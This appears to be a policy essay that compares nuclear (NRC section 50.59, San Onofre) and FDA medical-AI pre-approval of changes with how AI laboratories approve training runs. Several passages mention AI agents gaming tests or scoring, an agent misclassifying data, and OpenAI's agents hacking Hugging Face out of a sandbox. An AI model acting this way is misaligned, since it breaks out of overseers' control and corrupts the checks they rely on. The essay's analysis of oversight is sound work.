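On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to carry out a wholesale revision of its regulations. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule from July 2026, would change section 50.59 in two ways. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that the whole proposal could save the NRC and industry up to $1.86 billion combined.

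One proposed change would let operators use a probabilistic risk assessment to answer questions 1 and 2. This assessment combines the probabilities of many failures into estimates for the whole plant, including how often to expect severe damage to the reactor core and how often a large early release of radioactive material would follow. In 1999 the Commission did not let operators rely on these results, though it left the possibility open. Under the proposal, an operator could argue that an increase is minimal because the plant-wide estimates barely change. This would be allowed only if the NRC had accepted the risk model in an earlier application, the model fully covered the operator's change, and the plant kept its safety margins and layers of independent protection. Operators could still use engineering judgment instead.

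The other six questions would remain, so the digital controllers in the example above would still need an amendment. The plant's operator could not use even an excellent plant-wide risk figure to answer question 6.

The other proposed change, which covers methods of calculation, goes further. An operator could adopt a new method without prior approval if it checked its models against evidence and estimated their uncertainty under a programme that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had approved for that type of calculation. The NRC would then assess how an operator decides that a calculation is credible, instead of assessing each calculation. The NRC argues that computing has improved greatly since 1999 and that the present rule discourages operators from adopting more accurate tools. It says the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices in the US, has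 moved in the same direction.

The argument about better tools is reasonable, but the change would weaken the protection against an operator altering both the plant and the way it measures safety. The NRC expects the new route to be especially useful for advanced reactors, which often lack the experimental data that older designs have. Outside review of methods would probably also find the most errors for these reactors. The effect on safety would depend largely on how demanding the approved programmes were.

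The proposal is not yet law. The NRC published it on 16 July 2026, took comments until 31 August and planned a final rule for 26 February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). The first major reactor rule that the NRC completed under the order is a separate one on the use of test data from government demonstration reactors, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. Until a final rule on the proposal takes effect, operators continue to answer the eight questions in their present form.

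### What the rule takes for granted

Section 50.59 depends on the operator having a documented baseline, knowing the main ways accidents happen and being able to calculate how close the plant would come to its limits. An AI developer has only part of such a baseline, knows a little about the main ways its model could cause accidents and can barely calculate how close the model would come to its limits.

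An AI laboratory can record its baseline more exactly than a power plant can. It can store an exact copy of a model's parameters and system prompt and confirm that nothing has changed, whereas a plant can come to differ from its documents, as Millstone did. But a plant's safety analysis report also explains what each important part is for, and nobody can explain that for most of a model's parameters. The spreadsheet fine-tune might alter nearly all of them, and an engineer could not tell which alterations affect a function the safety case relies on. Test results show only how the approved version behaved on the tests.

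Even less is known about accidents. Laboratories can list harms that worry them, such as a model helping someone break into a network or an agent deleting a company's records, but they have no well-established account of how a change in training leads to each one. Questions 5 and 6 depend on such an account, because "different from any in the report" is a useful test only if the report covers most of what could happen. If the report covered only a few accidents, a careful engineer would have to send almost every fine-tune to a reviewer, and a less careful one would get used to answering no to both questions.

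The lack of calculable margins is the most serious gap. Before changing a plant, engineers can calculate how hot the fuel would get after a pipe break and compare the result with a fixed limit. An AI laboratory can compare a test score with a pass mark, but usually only after training, and no accepted method converts the score into an accident frequency. The laboratory therefore couldn't apply the 10% guide to the spreadsheet fine-tune, because it would have no starting frequency from which to calculate the 10%.

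The nuclear industry also began without all of this knowledge. The first version of the rule came more than a decade before the first full probabilistic study of reactor accidents, in 1975, and engineers relied heavily on judgment. But they were judging machines that people had designed part by part, using physics they understood fairly well, while an AI laboratory's engineers are judging a model produced by training. The nuclear precedent therefore gives only weak support for letting a laboratory's engineers decide that an increase in risk is minimal.

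Some parts of the rule don't require such knowledge and could carry over. A laboratory can keep its own version of the technical specifications, a short list of limits that nobody may change without approval, such as which networks an agent can reach. It can also copy question 8, because checking whether an agent has altered the tests or the scoring does not require predicting how a model will behave.

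The Commission's decision on installing equipment before approval may be just as useful. A laboratory could let an agent train and test a new version at its own expense, and require approval only before anyone uses it. As in the nuclear case, the preparatory work itself would have to be safe. That is plausible for fine-tuning on stored spreadsheets, but not for reinforcement learning that lets the model act on a live network, because the model could do damage before training ends.

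## The San Onofre steam generators and inspection after the fact

The NRC checks only a sample of the decisions that operators make under section 50.59, usually after they have acted on them. In 2009, NRC inspectors at the San Onofre plant in California sampled the file on its new steam generators and found nothing significantly wrong. One of the new generators leaked after 11 months of operation, and the plant never ran again.

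### What Edison replaced

San Onofre's Units 2 and 3 each had two steam generators. These are heat exchangers about 65 feet tall, in which hot water from the reactor runs through thousands of thin metal tubes and boils the water outside them. The tube walls also keep radioactive water away from the turbines. The original generators were wearing out, so the operator, Southern California Edison, planned to replace all four for about $680 million and hired Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to build the new ones. In June 2006, Edison told the NRC that it would make the replacement under section 50.59, according to *NRC Inspector General Report on San Onofre failure and CFR50.59* (2014).

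The new generators were as tall as the old ones, but each had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, weighed almost 24 tons more and had redesigned bars to stop the tubes vibrating. Edison did obtain licence amendments for a few related changes to the technical specifications, such as the limit for repairing worn tubes. When it screened the generators themselves, it identified three matters that needed a full evaluation, all of them changes in methods of calculation. Edison answered "not applicable" to the first seven of the rule's eight questions and "no" to the eighth, which concerns such methods.

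One of the three was a switch from ANSYS to ABAQUS, both computer programs for calculating stresses in the metal. Edison classified this as an adjustment within the existing method because the two programs' results differed by no more than 1% in test cases. If Edison had classified it as a new method, it would have had to show that the NRC had already approved ABAQUS for the intended use. Its evaluation did not address whether the NRC had done so.

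### The leak and its cause

On 31 January 2012, a radiation monitor at Unit 3 detected a leak from one of the steam generators. The leak was about 75 gallons a day, half the licence limit at full power, but it was growing, and operators shut the reactor down within hours. The NRC's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012) records Edison's estimate that a member of the public received less than a ten-thousandth of a millirem, against an annual limit of 100 millirem.

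The damage was much worse than expected from the leak. The NRC reported that more than 100 tubes in Unit 3 had worn against each other and that eight failed pressure tests. Unit 2 also had unexpected wear, but only two of its tubes had worn against each other. Edison proposed restarting Unit 2 at 70% power, but permanently closed both units in June 2013.

Steam and water rushing past the tubes had made them vibrate in a direction that the bars did not restrain. Mitsubishi's computer model had calculated flow speeds that were too low, so the design appeared to have a larger margin against vibration than it did. According to *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015), nobody in the nuclear industry had seen this kind of vibration in a steam generator before. Designers guarded against vibration in the other direction and assumed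 that this would prevent both.

The faulty model also undermined the classification, because engineers who trust a wrong calculation will in good faith give a wrong answer to question 2, on the likelihood of a malfunction. Question 8, on departures from recorded methods, did not cover the faulty calculation. An NRC inspector told the Inspector General's investigators that San Onofre's safety report had never described how engineers calculated the flow in the original generators. Legally, then, Edison had no recorded method to depart from.

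### What the inspectors examined in 2009

The NRC inspects each plant's use of section 50.59 every three years. From 24 August to 4 September 2009, a team of three reviewed 35 items at San Onofre: eight full evaluations, 15 changes that Edison had screened out, and 12 permanent modifications. One of the eight evaluations covered Unit 2's generators. The team concluded that Edison had been right not to seek an amendment for any of the changes.

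The NRC Office of the Inspector General later compared the generator file with the plant's safety report and found at least 14 changes in calculation methods that Edison had not listed in its screening. Two NRC managers who knew the rule well reviewed the file at the office's request. Both found shortcomings, including unsupported general claims, and thought the 2009 inspection should have caught at least some of them. One said he would have told Edison that its documentation was inadequate, perhaps early enough for the company to correct it before installation.

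Edison might have legitimately screened out some of the unlisted methods, so the incomplete file doesn't prove that it misclassified the change. By 2014 the NRC no longer had enough information to tell whether Edison had misclassified it. The office therefore concluded that there was "no assurance" the inspectors had reached the right answer, but did not conclude that they had reached the wrong one.

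The inspectors had little experience. Two of the three had become fully qualified about 14 months earlier, and the third was still in training. The inspector who reviewed the generator file had come to the job from college and was on roughly his second inspection of this kind. He spent two or three days on it, with help from his colleagues. The NRC had no formal course on inspecting 50.59 decisions. Its procedure allowed 172 to 212 hours for the whole inspection, or five to six hours for each of the 35 items. One of the managers who reviewed the file later said this was not enough for a good review.

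The inspection also came very late. The inspectors finished in September 2009, the month installation began in Unit 2, so a serious objection would have stopped a project Edison had already worked on for years. Two weeks after the inspectors left, Edison issued a slightly revised version of the file.

The inspectors recorded the number of each file they read but not what they checked in it, because NRC policy was not to document inspections that found nothing wrong. When investigators asked years later, the team leader could not remember whether the steam generators had been in the sample. The inspector may have noticed the gaps, asked Edison about them and received a good answer, but there is now no way to tell.

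The NRC had another chance to notice problems when operators sent in updated safety reports, which its staff were supposed to review within 90 days. World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem* reports that San Onofre submitted six updates in ten years and the NRC documented only two reviews. The Inspector General's office checked 21 updates more widely and found that staff had reviewed five on time and had taken more than a year to review nine others. Two of the employees responsible said the reviews were a low priority. These reports are the baseline for every later change, so the delays weakened more than one inspection.

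### Would prior approval have exposed the flaw?

NRC officials never agreed on whether the new generators had needed an amendment. In 2012 a team of NRC inspectors decided that ABAQUS was a new method, but that Edison could use it without approval because the NRC had accepted it at other plants for similar purposes. The team cited Edison only for a minor record-keeping violation. The Inspector General's office objected that the rule requires a method to have been approved for the "intended" application, not a similar one, and the inspector who had written up the decision conceded that his plan had probably been flawed. Edison's view had been that ABAQUS was not a new method, and the acting head of the NRC's reactor office also doubted that it was. He could not say whether the project as a whole had needed an amendment.

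Officials also disagreed about what an amendment review would have achieved. Elmo Collins, who had run the NRC's regional office, called the generators "basically unlicensable". He pointed out that the design allowed steam to make up as much as 95% of the flow by volume, when no other plant exceeded 90%, and said a reviewer would certainly have asked about it. His former deputy also thought the NRC would have rejected the design. But the deputy's successor and the acting head of the reactor office doubted that reviewers would have found the error. The successor's reason was that reviewers may accept the value a company reports from its model.

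Collins's argument is more specific, since experienced reviewers look for outliers of this kind. But he was speaking after the generators had failed, and asking about steam content might not have led anyone to the fault in the flow model. The NRC's review guidance was vague about vibration in steam generator tubes, according to Dapas and colleagues. After the leak, an NRC researcher ran a separate model of the flow, and its results did not match the company's. An amendment review would probably have caught the flaw if a reviewer had run a separate model like this, but reading Edison's documents more carefully might not have been enough.

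Edison maintained in 2012 that the NRC's first inspection report had found the design changes properly reviewed under section 50.59, and that such changes are common in replacement generators, according to Electricity Forum's *Southern California Edison receives nuclear inspection report*. Two years later, Edison had no immediate comment on the Inspector General's findings. The industry's record partly supported Edison. Since 1989, 53 of the 65 plants with steam generators had replaced them under the rule, and the former head of the reactor office said the NRC had had no trouble with the other replacements.

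Critics blamed both the company and the regulator. KPBS's *Inspector Faults Regulator On San Onofre Nuclear Plant Review* reports that Senator Barbara Boxer said Edison had failed to apply for a required amendment and the NRC "stood by and did nothing". The environmental group Friends of the Earth had petitioned the NRC in June 2012 to make Edison apply for one. An amendment would have let members of the public request a hearing, so the dispute was also about whether anyone outside the company and the agency could challenge the design beforehand. People who doubt that an NRC reviewer would have found the flaw can still reasonably object to losing that opportunity to challenge the design.

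### What the NRC changed afterwards

NRC staff completed their own review in March 2015 and listed 17 actions. Dapas and colleagues concluded that section 50.59 remained adequate even for large components, and that the problems with Edison's paperwork were "tangential" to the technical cause. Operators must verify that a design works before they ask whether it needs approval, and a separate regulation covers that verification. The NRC had cited Edison under that regulation and rated the Unit 3 violation as having low to moderate safety significance.

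This defence correctly describes the purpose of the rule. But if the regulator relies on the operator to verify the design and then reads only a sample of the resulting decisions, an error in the design calculation can pass both checks without anyone outside the company repeating the calculation.

The planned actions included workshops and formal training for inspectors, clearer guidance on changes in methods, and inspection procedures that would flag major modifications for technical experts to examine before operation. The staff did not recommend more inspection hours, arguing that training would make the existing hours more effective. They also saw no problem with a company designing a change to avoid needing approval, since a change that meets the criteria is acceptable whatever the motive. That is reasonable when the criteria capture what matters, but it also means that proposals will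 tend to cluster just inside the limits, where a small calculation error can leave a change outside them.

### How many files an inspector has to read

Pre-approval moves most of the regulator's work from before a change to after it. An average US reactor produced about 475 screenings and five full evaluations a year, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General. At that rate, San Onofre's two units would have produced about 2,850 screenings and 30 evaluations between one inspection and the next. The 2009 inspection team read eight evaluations, more than a quarter of the expected number, but only 15 screened-out changes, about one in 190 of the expected screenings.

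A short formula shows what such a sample can achieve. Let *p* be the share of pre-approved changes that somebody has misclassified, and *q* the chance that an inspector who reads a misclassified file recognises it. One file chosen at random then exposes a misclassification with probability *pq*, and fails to with probability 1 − *pq*. If the inspector reads *k* files and the results are independent, the probability of exposing at least one is

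1 − (1 − *pq*)^*k*

Suppose 2% of changes are misclassified. The table compares a perfect inspector with one who recognises three misclassified files in ten.

| Files read | Chance of exposing at least one, *q* = 1 | Chance of exposing at least one, *q* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 11% |
| 35 | 51% | 19% |
| 149 | 95% | 59% |
| 498 | over 99.9% | 95% |

If one change in 50 is misclassified, even a perfect inspector who reads 20 files will usually find no errors. Finding no errors in 20 files is therefore poor evidence that the operator classifies changes well. The weaker inspector would have to read more than three times as many files to reach the same confidence.

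The hypothetical laboratory pre-approves 340 small changes a week and checks 17 of them. At a 2% error rate, it misclassifies about seven a week. A perfect inspector would need roughly nine weeks to have a 95% chance of finding a misclassified change, and by then about 60 of them would have gone into the model. The weaker inspector would need about 30 weeks, and by then around 200 would have gone in.

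Finding one error shows that something is wrong with the classification, but doesn't locate the other errors. If a single misclassified change is dangerous, the laboratory has a 5% chance of sampling it and, with the weaker inspector, a 1.5% chance of sampling and recognising it. Random checks therefore can't be the main protection against one disastrous change, though they can reveal a bad process over time.

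NRC inspectors choose the items that seem most important for safety rather than sampling at random, which greatly improves the chance of reading a dangerous file. At San Onofre, this method put the generator file in the sample, but the inspection still failed to reveal the file's gaps. A laboratory could choose some files by risk and draw others at random so that it can estimate its overall error rate.

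The formula also assumes that each reading is independent, but people often miss the same things. An NRC specialist who reviewed the generator file in 2012 also missed the unlisted methods. He had checked that the safety report included every change on Edison's list, but he had not looked for changes in the report that were missing from the list. For an inspector who always compares only in that direction, *q* is zero for omissions from the list, however many files they read.

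Reading each file more slowly can reduce the total inspection time. At 15 minutes a file, the weaker inspector needs about 125 hours to read 498 files. If spending half an hour per file raised *q* from 0.3 to 0.9, reading 165 files would give the same 95% chance in about 83 hours. A laboratory can measure *q* by planting misclassified files, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands in its Claude Code study.

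### Records and inspectors for an AI laboratory

For such a check, a laboratory would first need a complete list of changes, including those an agent judged too trivial to assess. The training and release systems should generate the list automatically, because if the proposer compiles it, an inspector can't sample any changes the proposer left out.

For each change on the list, the laboratory should keep exact copies of the model and system prompt before and after, the training data and its origin, the scoring code, the amount of computing used and every test result, including failed attempts. Before putting the new version into use, it should also make a final record of why the change met each limit. In the spreadsheet example, an agent that files a new supplier's data under "already vetted" leaves a record that looks correct. An inspector could catch the error only by comparing the record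 with the laboratory's separate list of vetted suppliers.

Inspectors should be able to rerun the tests and compare the two versions themselves, as the NRC's researcher did with the flow model. They should also write down what they checked, even when they find nothing wrong, so a later investigator can tell a careful review from a quick one.

A laboratory's own staff could do much of this, provided they don't report to the people whose changes they inspect, but outsiders would be more credible. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed in September 2026 to embedding outside evaluators in the company and that OpenAI pledged to match it. Such evaluators could read files while a change is under way, which NRC inspectors seldom do, and could ask the engineers about it before anyone has a reason to defend a finished product. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that a company can give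 outsiders this kind of access, even if the public sees little of the evidence.

Another possibility is the external auditor in the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House that month. The Associated Press reports that the accord is voluntary. An audit of internal controls could also easily check only whether a laboratory followed its own procedure, much as the 2009 team focused on whether Edison had completed the 50.59 process. To test pre-approval properly, an auditor would have to choose the files, have the technical skill to dispute a classification, and be able to send a misclassified change back for individual review. The NRC can cite an operator for violating its rules, but an auditor whom the laboratory hires and can dismiss would depend on the laboratory to act on the audit's findings.

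## Pre-approved updates to medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a scheme for AI models that is comparable to the nuclear rule. A company that applies to sell a medical device containing AI can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists the changes it intends to make later and explains how it will test them. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without applying again.

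Unlike section 50.59, a PCCP applies to one device and permits only the changes it lists. FDA staff therefore read each plan before anyone uses it. If they find problems that the company can't fix, the company can withdraw the plan and still get the device authorized. Under both schemes, the company that proposes a change decides whether it falls within the limits.

### The law and the guidance

Companies must normally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting makers of AI devices get plans for some of these changes approved in advance, and in December 2022 Congress gave such plans a legal basis for medical devices in general. A company does not need a new application for a change consistent with its authorized plan, provided the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional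 Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024) explains how to write such a plan for AI. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. The new edition recommends the same three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact. It also covers labelling, changes that still need a new application, and example scenarios (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The guidance is not binding, but companies must follow the law and their own authorized plans.

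### What a plan contains

In the 2024 edition, the FDA recommends that a plan describe only a limited number of modifications, each specific enough to test. Suitable modifications include retraining the model on more data of the same kind, accepting images from additional makes of scanner, and improving performance for a particular group of patients. Each must keep the device within its intended use, the medical purpose for which the FDA authorized it. The company also states how often it expects to update the device, whether every hospital will get the same update, and whether updates will be automatic. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but suggests that companies set clear boundaries for them.

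The modification protocol covers how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update, and shows which methods apply to each planned modification. The company sets in advance the acceptance criteria each update must meet. It keeps the test data away from the model's developers and should generally collect that data at different sites from the training data, because a model could otherwise score well by learning the peculiarities of one hospital's scanner. The company should also compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, so that a series of small losses in performance is easier to notice.

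In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each modification on its own, including the risk that the device will work less well for some patients. It then considers how the modifications affect one another and their combined effect. For example, retraining an alarm and connecting it to a new sensor might each be safe alone, but the retrained alarm might make errors on the new sensor's data.

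### An alarm for intensive care

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices is software that reads heart signals, blood pressure and other measurements in an intensive care unit and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the company to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, stays within a fixed margin of the original device's.

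The FDA uses letters in place of numbers, so suppose that the original software detects 90% of cases and the margin is two percentage points. The retrained version gives significantly fewer false alarms and detects 89.5% of 2,000 test cases. Because these cases are only a sample, the company calculates a range of plausible values for the true sensitivity. If *s* is the measured sensitivity and *n* the number of cases, a 95% confidence interval is approximately

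*s* ± 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

This gives a range of 88.2% to 90.8%, all of it above the 88% limit, so the update passes. With only 400 test cases, the same score would give a range of 86.5% to 92.5%. The update would then fail, because the true sensitivity could plausibly be below the limit. (The calculation treats the original 90% as exact, which a real analysis would not.)

An update that passes its tests falls within the pre-approved plan because the FDA authorized both the change and the method of testing it. The company can release the update after revising the labelling and telling users.

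In the FDA's other scenario for this device, the company retrains the model and finds that it can now predict instability before it begins. The company wants to add prediction to the device's claimed uses. Although sensitivity has not fallen and an early warning might save lives, the update needs a new application because the plan included no methods for testing predictions. For instance, the plan did not specify how early a prediction could come and still count as correct, or how to count an alarm when staff treated the patient in time to prevent instability.

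### When an update fails or leaves the plan

If an update fails its acceptance criteria and the company can't resolve the failure, the FDA expects the company to record the failure and not release the update. The company can repeat the test if it investigates and finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a fault in the computer that ran the test.

Without a limit on retesting, a company could eventually pass by luck. If each bad update has a 5% chance of passing and the company tests ten, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Reusing test data creates a different problem, because developers gradually learn what does well on it. The FDA suggests that companies explain how they will prevent this. The problem would be worse at a laboratory whose agents can train dozens of candidate models in a night.

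A company can also depart from its plan by changing how it measures success. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for a group of patients, as its plan allows, but has to use a different reference standard (the method for determining the right answer). The update needs a new application even though the plan listed the retraining, much as a new calculation method can require an amendment under the nuclear rule.

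Some changes outside a plan are too minor to need FDA approval, and the company only has to document them. Changing the plan itself usually needs approval. If a company departs from its plan, the device is generally considered "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction.

### Records and notices to users

The company documents each update and its analysis of why the update fits the plan in its quality system, the procedures and records that device makers must maintain. If it later applies for some other change, it summarizes the updates already made under the plan. The FDA uses this summary to understand the current device and does not intend to re-review whether those updates were adequate. A company could therefore misclassify an update as fitting the plan, describe it to the FDA and face no questions.

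The FDA relies partly on noticing harm after a device is in use. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, rates the agency's power to correct mistakes as strong because the FDA can recall devices, require changes to them and make companies monitor them after sale. These powers work best when someone can connect an injury to a device. If an update makes an alarm slightly less sensitive, the alarm might miss a few more patients a year without anyone suspecting the update.

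The company should state in the labelling that the device uses machine learning and has an authorized plan, and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. As it releases updates, the company should explain what changed, what data it used and how well the current version performs. For example, a nurse who has learned to distrust an alarm needs to know when an update has made it more reliable. The FDA also recommends that a device's public summary describe the planned modifications, the tests and the performance each update must achieve, although companies can withhold trade secrets.

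### How widely companies use plans

Most makers of AI devices do not use these plans. In a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, Patryk Dabek of Washington University School of Medicine and colleagues examined AI devices from 2023 to 2025 and saw the low uptake as a "missed opportunity" to improve devices, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI enabled devices*.

Much of that period came before the final guidance, so some companies may not have known what the FDA would accept. A company that never intends to retrain its model also has no use for a plan. A more lasting obstacle is that a plan covers only changes the company can foresee when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that makers of innovative AI often can't foresee them. Because uptake is low, there is not yet much experience from which to judge whether pre-approved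 updates are safe.

One company has used a pre-approved plan to update Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the plan's conditions. The new version had to meet the original device's targets for sensitivity and for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly identifies. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The company also had to confirm that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients. The plan suited Fibresolve because the software makes one diagnosis, and sensitivity and specificity measure most of what can go wrong. One update is too few to tell how often such plans allow bad updates.

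### The European Union's version

The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the law's requirements, before it goes on sale. The provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 43(4), as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after going on sale. Changes to these systems "shall not constitute a substantial modification" if they were "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and included in the technical documentation.

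*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* says that the Act does not specify how much detail the provider must give about these changes, and treats the FDA's plans as the most developed model available. The level of detail matters because "retrain the model to improve accuracy" and "retrain on images from these three scanners until sensitivity reaches 92%" both describe a change in advance, but only the second gives an assessor something to evaluate.

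The EU's separate law on medical devices also has no direct equivalent of the Act's "substantial modification", so a change that satisfies one law may not satisfy the other. A proposed reform would add PCCPs to the device law. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the cost and paperwork of a new assessment now often lead companies to sell a model that never changes. A fixed model avoids bad updates but can become less accurate as patients and medical practice change.

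### What a general model lacks

The intensive care alarm has one purpose, and the FDA can require a new application before the company sells it for another. When retraining unexpectedly taught the model to predict instability, the company needed approval to sell it for that use. But users of a general model can try a new ability as soon as they have access to the model, whether or not the developer advertises the ability. If the spreadsheet fine-tune also made the invented laboratory's office model better at finding security flaws in software, users could discover this by asking it to find some. An intended use of "helping office workers" would exclude very little, so the laboratory would have to look for abilities it never meant to add.

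A general model also has no single error rate. Doctors can usually establish whether a patient became unstable, and a company can assemble test cases that resemble the patients its alarm will serve. But nobody can draw a representative sample of everything people will ask an office model, and many requests have no agreed right answer. The laboratory could set a limit for accuracy on spreadsheet tasks, as the alarm's maker does for sensitivity, but meeting it would be weak evidence that the model had not become more likely to delete a company's records.

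Under the FDA's guidance, an update must also preserve any performance it might affect but was not meant to change. The company can list what that includes for the alarm, but for a general model it could include almost anything the model does. Assessing how changes affect each other would be just as hard. A plan with five modifications has 10 possible pairs, while the laboratory's 340 small changes in one week have 57,630.

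Developers often use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to grade open-ended answers. The FDA's guidance on plans sets no accuracy standard for these AI judges, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026). If a company picks the version that a judge scores highest, it will tend to favour versions that benefit from the judge's mistakes, and a second high score from the same judge then adds little evidence. The paper proposes that companies document an independent clinical evaluation whenever a judge has selected an update under a plan. This is sensible, although the paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether its proposals are feasible, and that 19 of its 66 references are preprints, papers that have not yet been peer reviewed.

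### The FDA's own difficulty with generative AI

The FDA faces the same problem when a medical device contains a general model. As of April 2026 it had authorized no generative AI devices, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. In August it asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that does not change its policy.

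The FDA is considering whether to evaluate these devices somewhat as medical authorities evaluate doctors, through structured assessments of knowledge and reasoning that don't test every situation a doctor might meet. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says this would require dramatic changes to the current system and almost certainly new legislation.

Testing AI models with exams, as we do doctors, doesn't require a complete list of what a model might do. But an examiner can assume that a doctor who answers hard questions also understands many easier things the exam leaves out. That assumption is much less safe for an AI model, which can solve a difficult problem and fail at a simple one. Retraining also produces a different model, so an earlier version's exam result doesn't qualify the new one. The FDA suggests that companies could rerun the benchmark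 tests on a modified device, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*. Pre-approval would then let companies release any version that passes, and its safety would depend heavily on how well the tests covered new abilities and rare failures.

Many medical products also rely on a model from another company, which may update it after the device goes on sale, National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* notes. The device's maker can't list changes in its plan if it doesn't control or know about them. Some of the discussion paper's 26 questions concern AI agents and files about the underlying models, according to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026). The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, RAPS's *GenAI* reports.

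The medical scheme suits AI laboratories best when they have narrowed what a model can do. If a laboratory built a tool that only copied figures from invoices into a spreadsheet, it could state the intended use, measure the error rate and keep a sealed set of invoices for testing. It could then pre-approve retraining on new invoice formats, as long as the tool had no other access and users could not ask it for anything else. Retraining the underlying general model in the same way would change every product built on it, and the invoice test would cover only one of them.

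## How AI laboratories approve training runs and updates today

Nuclear operators and device makers classify their own changes within limits that a regulator has accepted. AI laboratories classify their own changes too, but they also mostly set the limits. Anthropic and OpenAI have published frameworks that name who decides on overall risk and on major releases, but none of these frameworks requires a named person to approve each training run. So unless a company has stricter internal rules, most of its training goes ahead under some form of standing permission.

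### Anthropic's periodic risk reports

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, gives a Responsible Scaling Officer the duty of approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions". The policy doesn't define "relevant", and the same officer decides how to interpret the policy. Depending on how broadly they read the word, the officer could comply by approving every pretraining run or only a few releases a year.

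Anthropic's main decision is about its Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report describes what the company's models can do, what safeguards they have and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and which development and release plans can go ahead based on it. If the report's argument depends heavily on other companies' models posing similar risks, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve the report.

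Approving several months of plans at once is close to pre-approval. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, and it suggests that a developer could write one analysis for "a broad category of models" instead of one for each release. But a Risk Report has no list of limits that an engineer could check the next fine-tune against. Anthropic found lists of required controls too rigid for future models and asks for a strong argument instead. In 2024 it also decided against having its board pre-approve evaluations, because its most accurate tests changed too often. This flexibility is reasonable when so little is known about how models fail, but it would make it hard for an outsider to show that anyone had misclassified a change.

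Anthropic can start using a new model internally between reports. If it determines that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The next Risk Report discusses how the company made such decisions and whether they still look reasonable. For the public, this is a form of notify and proceed. Anthropic also reviews models before using them internally. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on a "pre-internal-deployment review process", although the policy itself does not mention one.

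Anthropic must arrange an outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if the company concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important information. The company revised that threshold in July and says it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Reviewers get 30 days to comment, but approval does not have to wait for their comments. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but does not focus on whether the results were good.

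According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Earlier versions also required new evaluations after a set increase in computing power or a set period. The current version commits the company to delays only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a significant lead, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in others.

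### OpenAI's three stages

Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the more dangerous "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

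In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described three stages: research, internal deployment to employees, and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group "may" take part in these decisions, so it doesn't necessarily review each one. During research, OpenAI trains its most capable (frontier) models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) without live internet access.

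In effect, OpenAI limits where a model can act rather than how it can change. Researchers at the invented laboratory could alter the spreadsheet mix 50 times in a sandbox, and the review would happen just before the model got access to employees' files. This avoids predicting the effect of each fine-tune, which nobody can do well. But it depends on the sandbox containing the model and on reviewers catching any bad behavior the model learned there.

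In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research systems, and it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. If a sandbox fails, every change that researchers made assuming it would hold loses part of its justification.

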